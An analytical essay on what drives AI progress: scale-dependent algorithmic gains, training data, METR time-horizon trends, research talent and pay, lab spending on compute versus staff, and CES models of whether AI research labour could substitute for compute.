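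The most direct evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a very small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones to measure how much compute each improvement had saved. Most had saved little. Newer schedules for shrinking the steps a network takes during training raised efficiency by less than 5%, while a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers, raised it by a factor of 1.87. Four improvements that would have raised efficiency 3.4-fold if their gains had multiplied raised it only 1.3-fold together. After adding estimates from other papers, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023.

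They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. They measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, meaning the LSTM needed 6.3 times the compute to reach the same loss. At about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the transformer was 26 times as efficient.

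Between those two points, compute rose 30-fold and the transformer's advantage grew about fourfold. As a rough extrapolation, if the same relationship continued up to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would be about 14,000 times. The paper fits curves to all its runs, adds other improvements, and arrives at a total gain of 21,400 times by 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 91% of this gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a correction to how labs divide compute between model size and training data. The old rule put too much into model size, which wasted more compute as training runs grew.

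Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much less algorithms would have improved efficiency without growth in compute. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same inventions would have improved efficiency by only 155 times instead of 21,400, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. The paper may understate the effect because it counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, as a fixed twofold gain. Two later studies found gains of 7 and 20 times, which grew with scale.

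The result also casts doubt on the idea that software progress has a single rate. If a series of models share the same modern design and each is trained with more compute than the last, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers.

This is the best reply to the objection that software outpaces hardware, but it gives compute only shared credit, because the extra factor of about 140 between 155 and 21,400 required both larger training runs and the invention of the transformer. A lab that had kept scaling up LSTMs would have gained much less from its chips. Forethought adds that compute also makes such inventions easier to spot, since at today's scale even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM.

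The main weakness is the extrapolation. The largest transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, so the estimate at 10²³ is five or six orders of magnitude beyond the data. In the rough calculation above, if the second measurement had been 20 instead of 26, the advantage at 10²³ FLOP would be about 3,300 times instead of 14,000. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two slopes by 25%, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to almost 36,000 times, even with the curve fixed to a measured point. The two large changes accounted for most of the gain in every version, so that finding is better supported than the size of the gain.

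They also found little earlier research on scaling up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments all used one body of text, so they could not detect any gain from better data.

### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to training data that is larger and much closer to the tasks people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and questions. Millidge acknowledges offering little detailed evidence, but suggests training old and new designs on both old and new data to see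 which change matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both made it about 15 times as efficient (a gain of 1.57 times a year), well below the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

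That is much slower than any of the main estimates of software progress. The experiment was too small to detect gains that appear only at large scale, and it left out artificially generated data and post-training. Its authors also warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse data. The result therefore supports Millidge's view for small models but doesn't settle whether it holds for frontier models.

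Ho believes that data and scale both matter, but thinks data explains somewhat more of the progress over the past year or so, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. This weakens the first premise if it refers only to training runs. But labs' total compute kept growing quickly, and they used much of it to run experiments and generate data.

Some of the gains credited to data also come from compute. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of its training compute. But the original had to be trained first, so the two together took 103% of the original's compute. Researchers normally count only the small model's training run, which makes the saving look like software progress. The same happens when a large model writes the training text for a smaller one.

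By contrast, labs can buy data from human experts without buying chips. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply this data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big labs. To the extent that this spending drives progress, the link between the first and third premises is weaker than it seems.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues combine compute and software in a single forecast. Its time horizons come from METR, a non-profit that gives AI systems tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. METR then fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

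Let *C* be training compute, *E* experiment compute and *A* the efficiency of software, so that effective compute is *A* × *C*. The model makes three assumptions:

- The time horizon depends only on effective compute.
- Experiment compute is the only input to software progress. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to E^λ / A^β, where λ reflects the return on more experiments and β how quickly improvements get harder to find.
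- Training and experiment compute grow at the same rate.

For software to improve at a steady rate, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, which means that *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*. The time horizon grows at the combined rate of training compute and software, multiplied by its elasticity with respect to effective compute. This gives:

growth of time horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

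The paper infers from the steady growth of both time horizons and compute up to 2025 that the elasticity is constant. It estimates the elasticity at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the time horizon grows 3.4-fold a year if compute quadruples every year. That is one doubling every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. If compute only doubles every year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and the time horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

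Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the elasticity is constant using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share methods but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic plot, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models that used their compute inefficiently. The researchers do not regard the test as decisive, because most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

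The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon (167 working hours) at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute are diminishing, as the flattening line might indicate, the delays would be longer. The model also assumes that changes in compute growth affect capability immediately, whereas Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expects a lag of perhaps two to three years.

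These delays depend heavily on the second assumption. If experiment compute is the only thing that improves software, slower compute growth must slow software progress in proportion, whatever researchers do. This is very close to the claim that compute sets the pace, which the forecast would need to establish to count as evidence for the first two premises. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption plausible and contestable, and say they chose it partly because it simplifies the result.

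The historical data fit equally well with the rival assumption that research labour drives software progress and improves efficiency 3.5-fold a year, however much compute the lab has. Under that assumption, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, growth in the time horizon would fall by about a quarter instead of a half. If software improved 10-fold a year, the fall would be less than a fifth. Compute, staff and software all grew steadily up to 2025, so the trends cannot show which of them caused the others. The test on Llama and Qwen cannot either, because it holds software fixed.

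When the paper adds researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. The result is similar, but it depends on an assumption about how easily labour can replace compute, and on OpenAI's staff growing by only 1.6 times a year. AI systems that do research could increase the supply of labour much faster.

### Task lengths measured in 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements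 above 16 hours were unreliable because the test suite had too few tasks that long.

Recent AI progress has been too fast to be simply proportional to compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised test suite of January 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year to sustain that pace. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute has grown only threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and gains in compute per dollar are far too small to close the gap.

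The same commentary suggests that compute could explain the faster pace. Labs had recently begun to make heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts at a task. A lab that raises the share of its compute used for reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% gives that training ten times as much compute without buying more chips. It can't repeat that increase, so the commentary predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. Better software or help from AI in research could also explain the faster pace.

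Part of the acceleration might be an artefact of the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. But this does not explain the increase from 5 hours to 12, which is above that range. Other changes to the method have little effect on the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although individual time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3.

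None of this tests the forecast delays, because the projected slowdown in compute has not begun. It does make a delay in reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability less likely. One month is 167 hours of work, slightly less than four doublings from the 12 hours of February 2026. AI would reach it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubled every seven months, the old pace, or in mid-2027 if it doubled every four months. Both dates are too early for a slowdown that starts in 2028 to have much effect. If the starting point is instead the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, AI would reach one month in early 2029 at the old pace, and some delay would be possible.

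A one-month time horizon on METR's tasks may be far from a month of real work. METR has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons at 80% reliability with figures from use inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap was growing.

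METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

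## How scarce research talent is

Better software and data account for perhaps half of AI progress, depending on the estimate, and until recently people did nearly all the work behind them. If good researchers are rare, a shortage of them may limit progress more than a shortage of chips does. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025) calls human talent a core engine of the AI sector, because skilled workers design the chips and run the data centres as well as developing the algorithms. On that view, the supply of compute also depends partly on people.

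### What researchers said in 2022

CSET's survey is the most direct evidence that talent is scarcer than compute. In the spring and summer of 2022, Gelles and colleagues wrote to people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and to others with AI jobs found through LinkedIn. Their lists had about 31,000 addresses, and they received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, so fewer than 2% of the people listed took part. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked at universities and 29% in industry.

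Respondents first considered the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, and 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the project's success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. This is the survey's best-known result, but it shows little about scarcity, because an essential input can still be easy to get.

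Respondents also said what they would spend the money on first if their current project's budget doubled, which is a closer measure of the binding constraint. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers or data than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

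Respondents answered differently about the whole field than about their own projects. When asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that it was more compute, the highest figure for any of five factors, while 32% strongly agreed that it was more researchers. For the next decade, 53% strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive progress, compared with 40% for compute and 35% for researchers. Many of the people who would have hired first for their own work therefore thought that compute had mattered more than researchers for AI as a whole.

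The survey is weak evidence about frontier labs today because it took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and most respondents were academics. In an interview for AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggested that academics without much compute had already chosen subfields and projects that needed little, and so did not feel the lack of it.

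The scale of computing has changed even more. So few respondents had used large amounts that Gelles and colleagues merged the top two categories, grouping projects that used about 50,000 chip-hours with those that used more than 500,000. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses 500,000 chip-hours in five hours. The respondents who used the most compute worried most about having enough, and wanted more. Gelles and colleagues accepted that compute was holding back progress towards more general models, but thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. Those researchers worked on the kind of model that frontier labs now build.

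CSET also believed at the time that the computing needs of the largest models were growing more slowly, but compute for the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year until at least 2024.

### Five decades of output

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* makes a statistical case for the importance of people. It uses a standard formula from economics:

output = *A* × compute^0.2 × labour^0.8

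Compute is the stock of computing power in the United States, which the paper derives from official figures on investment in computers and the falling price of a given computing speed. Labour is the number of Americans employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. Output is the number of AI papers or patents published in a year, or a score on benchmarks such as chess ratings and image recognition. *A* is everything else that affects productivity.

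With these elasticities, the formula fits five decades of data reasonably well, accounting for 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and between 66% and 79% in the benchmark measures. But all these series rise over time, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while benchmark performance doubled roughly every three, faster than the formula predicts. The paper suggests that AI's share of all computing was probably growing, whereas the formula treats it as constant. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

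Even if the elasticities are right, which input contributes more to progress also depends on how fast each one grows. Suppose compute triples in a year and the number of researchers grows by 30%. The extra compute multiplies output by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and the extra researchers multiply it by 1.3^0.8, or 1.23. Researchers would contribute more than compute only if their number grew by more than about 32%.

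The elasticities are also open to doubt, because *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* inferred them from payroll data rather than estimating them from the history of AI. In a competitive market where this formula holds, an input's elasticity equals its share of income. If 1% more staff raises output by 0.8%, a firm gains by hiring until payroll reaches 80% of its income. In the American scientific research industry in 2017, payroll was about 80% of value added, so the paper gave labour an elasticity of 0.8 and compute the remaining 0.2. It treats 0.2 as an upper bound for compute, because that share also covers other inputs such as energy.

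This method suits a laboratory with many scientists and modest equipment, but it can be badly misleading for an AI lab. Value added is revenue minus payments to other firms for goods and services, so it excludes the rent a lab pays a cloud company for chips. Payroll could then be 80% of value added even if the lab spent most of its money on compute.

### What AI companies spend

Epoch AI broke down the costs of three AI companies, including the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The cost shares below are based on its figures.

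| Company and period | Research and training compute | Compute for running models | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 42% | 28% | 30%, with other costs | – |
| Minimax, first nine months of 2025 | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

The two kinds of compute together made up 70% of spending at Anthropic, 57% at Minimax and 62% at Z.ai. The Anthropic figures, which rest on press reports, are the least certain.

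The pay-based method gives a very different answer for these companies. Excluding the cost of running models, compute made up 75% of combined spending on research compute and staff at Minimax, 72% at Z.ai, and at least 59% at Anthropic, where the staff figure includes other costs. By the paper's reasoning, compute would then have an elasticity of about 0.6 to 0.75, and labour 0.25 to 0.4. Counting only research staff would raise compute's share, while excluding the final training runs would lower it. Companies that buy ahead of revenue and lose money are also far from the settled market the method assumes, so these numbers are no better as measurements than 0.2 and 0.8, but they do show that the high elasticity for labour comes from the choice of industry.

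Anthropic's filings for its planned stock-market listing give firmer figures for 2026. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). That was 53% of its operating costs, which come to $17 billion based on revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion. For the third quarter, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures that imply costs of $17.6 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) puts compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion of that. Employees cost $1.7 billion, just over a sixth as much, according to the amended filing (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

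These companies have in effect answered CSET's question about a doubled budget. When Anthropic's money multiplied, the company spent most of it on compute. But much of that compute serves customers and grows with sales, so the answer is less clear for research alone.

### Headcount and compute

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than compute. By Epoch AI's count, which relies on press reports, headcount has grown about 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic. Spending on compute has tripled each year at OpenAI and quadrupled at Anthropic. The table shows how much each input would multiply yearly output under the two sets of elasticities, assuming each company's compute grows as fast as its spending on compute.

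| Company | Elasticities (compute, labour) | Effect of compute | Effect of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | 0.7, 0.3 | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| Anthropic | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| Anthropic | 0.7, 0.3 | 2.6× | 1.4× |

With the elasticities from the long-run study, hiring contributed more than compute at both companies, even though headcount grew more slowly. With elasticities like those implied by the labs' own spending, compute contributed about twice as much as hiring. The growth rates are much better known than the elasticities, so better data on headcount would not resolve the disagreement. Headcount is also a crude measure of research labour, because it includes sales and support staff and leaves out the research that AI systems now do.

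Slow hiring doesn't show that a lab has all the people it wants. A lab that can't find good researchers and a lab that would rather buy chips will both have fast-growing compute and slow-growing staff.

### What limits researchers in practice

Researchers at the labs have described waiting for compute. The most quoted is Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google DeepMind's Gemini models when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024. Douglas said most labs were "somewhat compute bound", because there were always more experiments they could run. It was also Douglas who guessed that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme about five times faster, which implies an elasticity of 0.7. (The host, Dwarkesh Patel, called it 0.5 on air, apparently by dividing five by ten.)

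The 0.7 figure falls in the range implied by the labs' spending, but Douglas had mostly worked on making finished models run faster, with some work on training. The question began with chips for experiments, but his answer covered the whole programme, which could also use extra compute for larger training runs, so the elasticity of research alone might be quite different.

In Douglas's account of daily work, researchers have long lists of ideas, and writing the code is not the hardest part. They try an idea on small models, check whether the gain holds as the models grow, and if it doesn't, work out why. Some changes help small models but hurt large ones. Since no lab can test everything at full scale, someone has to decide from very incomplete results which ideas deserve more compute.

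Douglas asked why labs couldn't simply add hundreds or thousands of people if the work is so valuable. Google had roughly 180,000 employees, many of them excellent engineers, and had not found a way to put them all to work on Gemini. Douglas answered that compute to test ideas and "taste" about which ideas to test limited the team more than engineering effort did. Since taste is a form of talent, his account supports the view that labs are short of both compute and exceptional people, but gives little support to the idea that they are short of people in general.

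The limit also varies between teams. On the same podcast, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic said a shortage of talented engineers was a big bottleneck for interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Bricken's team had many ideas to test and needed people who could build the experiments quickly and without bugs. AI systems now do much of that kind of engineering, so the shortage may have eased.

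Companies also use compute to recruit. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information that having "the most compute per researcher" was a strategic advantage, both in doing the work and in attracting the best people (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some of Meta's offers guaranteed access to advanced AI hardware, according to a Wired report relayed by CTech. That guarantee would matter little to researchers if they could get plenty of chips anywhere.

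### What high pay shows

The strongest sign in the past two years that research talent is scarce is how much companies will pay for it. In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering its rivals' researchers pay that had been rare outside professional sport. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collected the reports. The New York Times put Meta's deal with Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, at $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Tulloch declined but joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models, received more than $200 million.

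Companies have also struck deals with other firms to get their staff. Entrepreneur reported that Google signed a $2.7 billion agreement with the start-up Character.AI that gave it access to the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and a licence to the technology.

The individual figures are uncertain. A Meta spokesman called the reports of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", and the company also disputed a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. Much of the pay was in stock, which can lose value. But the competition for staff was real. Altman said that nobody significant had accepted such an offer, but Fortune reported that people began leaving OpenAI within days.

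Anthropic's filing is better evidence because it covers all employees and comes from the company's accounts. Kabir reports that compensation cost an average of $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 million a year. Together with the quarterly total, that implies about 5,300 employees.

High pay for AI researchers can reflect scarce, expensive compute as well as scarce talent, because a researcher's value depends partly on how much compute they direct. If a researcher directs $100 million of compute a year and makes it 10% more productive, the lab gets results that would otherwise have required another $10 million of compute. It could pay that researcher almost $10 million a year and still come out ahead. If the lab's budget grows and the researcher directs $1 billion of compute a year, the same skill is worth $100 million a year. Pay could therefore rise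 tenfold without good researchers becoming any rarer.

This reasoning makes the reported offers plausible. Deitke's deal averages $62.5 million a year. A 10% improvement on $625 million of compute would cover that, and Anthropic alone spent an estimated $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025. Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year on compute per employee, so the average employee would have to make that compute about 17% more productive to cover their pay. This comparison is rough because many employees do no research and much of the compute serves customers.

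Very high pay requires both expensive compute and a shortage of people who can use it unusually well. If thousands of people could deliver the same 10% improvement, they would compete for the job and pay would fall far below $10 million. High pay therefore shows that the best researchers are scarce, but not that adding ordinary ones would speed up progress.

Pay also reflects competition between companies. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta gains a skilled person and perhaps some knowledge of how OpenAI works, but the total number of researchers stays the same. A company may pay a lot to gain ground on a competitor even if the move does nothing for AI progress overall. Rich companies can also afford to pay more. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that $100 million could be a reasonable price for an AI superstar at a company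 like Meta, which made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024.

Labs' internal records could show whether compute or talent is the tighter limit. If compute is the limit, finished experiment designs wait for chips, and a new cluster speeds up research even without new hires. If talent is the limit instead, the new cluster sits partly idle or is used to test weaker ideas, and research speeds up only when good people arrive. Labs presumably know how long their experiments wait, but they rarely publish such figures.

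The distribution of pay would also help show whether researchers are scarce in general or valuable because of the compute they direct. If compute is the reason, pay should be much higher for those who control large clusters than for equally skilled colleagues who don't. A general shortage would raise pay for both. Anthropic's high average suggests that large rewards reach well beyond a few research leaders, which fits a general shortage. But it also fits a very successful company sharing its gains with a small staff. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $6.6 million per employee, only slightly below Nvidia's.

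A sharp fall in the price of compute would be an especially useful test of whether good researchers are the limit. If the researcher in the example saves 10% of a $100 million compute bill and the same chips then cost half as much, the saving falls from $10 million to $5 million. The researcher's pay should fall too, unless the lab buys so many more chips that its total bill recovers. If good researchers were the limit, cheaper chips would leave more hardware idle for lack of worthwhile ideas, and labs would bid even more for the people who have them.

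## Whether more research labour can replace compute

Frontier labs pay their best researchers extremely well but spend far more on chips than on staff. This spending doesn't show what a lab could achieve with much more research labour and the same compute. For a long time that question hardly mattered, because no lab could hire a hundred times as many good researchers, but AI systems that do research could supply labour on that scale.

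### A formula for research output

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- *Y* is research output, here the speed at which AI software improves.
- *K* is the compute available for research.
- *L* is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- *α* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
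- *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. It can't exceed 1, and lower values make replacement harder.

Setting *K*, *L* and *Y* to 1 at today's levels makes the weight *α* equal to today's elasticity of output with respect to compute.

If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, and *ρ* is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero and output approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (*α* = 0.5) and *ρ* = −0.4, that ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even unlimited labour could not make software improve six times as fast as it does today. With *ρ* = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. If *ρ* is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

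Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) explains that it measures how easily firms switch between inputs when relative prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will use about *σ*% more compute per worker. The table gives research output as a multiple of today's, with compute held fixed and labour and compute weighted equally.

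| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no ceiling |

The choice of *ρ* makes only a modest difference for a tenfold increase in labour, but it matters enormously for a thousandfold increase, which is far larger than any lab has experienced.

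The ceilings also depend on the weight given to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts this weight at about two-thirds, based on compute's share of frontier labs' research spending. With that weight, the ceilings fall from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6.

### The case for a low ceiling

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that research needs data from experiments as well as thought, and that the two are probably complements. Among the software fields Epoch AI compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests that the two are linked because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. But the two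 trends may have a common cause, and Epoch AI accepts that their similar rates don't show how far thought could replace experiments.

Epoch AI uses a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put *σ* between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI concludes that this is low enough to stop a software-only acceleration before it has made software ten times as efficient. A *σ* of 0.7 corresponds to a *ρ* of −0.43 and a ceiling of 5. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites a 2021 estimate by the same economists that ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, so the ceiling could be as low as 2.

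Epoch AI also points out that researchers have automated parts of their work for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and more recently AI coding tools, yet science has not accelerated dramatically. This is evidence that the tasks within research complement each other. It is weaker evidence about compute, since a scientist with a better software library may still be short of ideas or time. Epoch AI calls its own evidence low in quality and doesn't rule out a *σ* of 1 or more.

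### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson's reply, the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives seven reasons to expect a higher *ρ* in AI research than in factories, listed in roughly increasing order of importance.

*ρ* is hard to estimate even in ordinary industries, because prices, technology and demand all change at once. That is a good reason to distrust the estimate of 0.7, but the true value could be lower just as easily as higher.

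**Time to adapt.** Studies covering longer periods find values of *ρ* closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms can't use a sudden influx of workers well until they have found new methods of production. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. But a new way of doing research also needs testing, and if the tests involve training models, compute limits the speed of the reorganisation. Compute would still matter even if *ρ* were zero, since a hundred times the labour would give only ten times the output.

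In the data behind typical estimates, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Forecasts about AI researchers apply the same formula to changes of a thousandfold or more, and nobody has tested it over that range. This undermines both the ceiling of 6 and any confident forecast that there is no ceiling.

Manufacturing studies measure what happens when a firm adds workers of the same kind, but AIs doing research might also become cleverer or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one rather than its median one. That is above the ceiling of 5.7 for *ρ* = −0.4. Eight guesses about a hypothetical staff are weak evidence, but the point about quality is sound, because a researcher with good judgement wastes fewer experiments.

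If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many tests on models of a given ability with the same chips, so the supposedly fixed supply of compute effectively grows along with labour.

A sceptic can answer that the only useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, perhaps 1% as large. As the largest runs grow, these experiments need more compute too, and better software doesn't increase the number a lab can run. Davidson doubts that labs need such large experiments. The note adds that the world's capacity to run them has fallen over the past decade without slowing software progress. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019 and the compute used in the largest training runs 4- to 5-fold, so the number of such experiments the world could run has roughly halved each year. But individual labs also took a growing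 share of the world's chips. A lab that uses a hundred times as much compute for both its final run and its research can still run as many experiments of that relative size as before.

Small experiments are an imperfect replacement for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of transformers over older networks grew with scale, so a lab that tested only small models would have underestimated it.

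Davidson finds it hard to believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat hard to believe less than thirtyfold. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. Factories have few equivalent options. A washing-machine plant, for example, can't test its products at a thousandth of their size. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. The argument also depends on the weight given to compute. If that weight is two-thirds, a maximum speed-up of thirtyfold requires a *ρ* of about −0.12 instead of −0.2.

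In the CES formula with a negative *ρ*, the scarcer input limits progress even when the other is plentiful. AI could also improve through better training data, small experiments, or better tools around an existing model, and one route that needs little compute might be enough to get around that limit. But it isn't clear that any route needs little compute. Generating training data takes inference compute, and a lab still has to train a model on the data to find out whether it helps.

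Davidson concludes that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The note puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year on the same hardware, at 10% to 40%. Within Davidson's range of *ρ*, and assuming equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research by between 6 and 10 times, and a 100,000-fold increase speeds it up by between 20 and 316 times. Someone who accepts the argument about small-scale tests and experiments that need less compute can therefore expect a large early acceleration without deciding whether the speed-up has a ceiling.

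### The growth in compute per researcher

The growth of compute and research labour since 2012 is another reason to doubt that they are strong complements. In the dozen years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the current boom, compute for the largest training runs grew roughly 100-million-fold, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew perhaps 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Compute per researcher therefore rose at least 10,000-fold, yet neither input became a hard limit, since labs still pay heavily for more of both.

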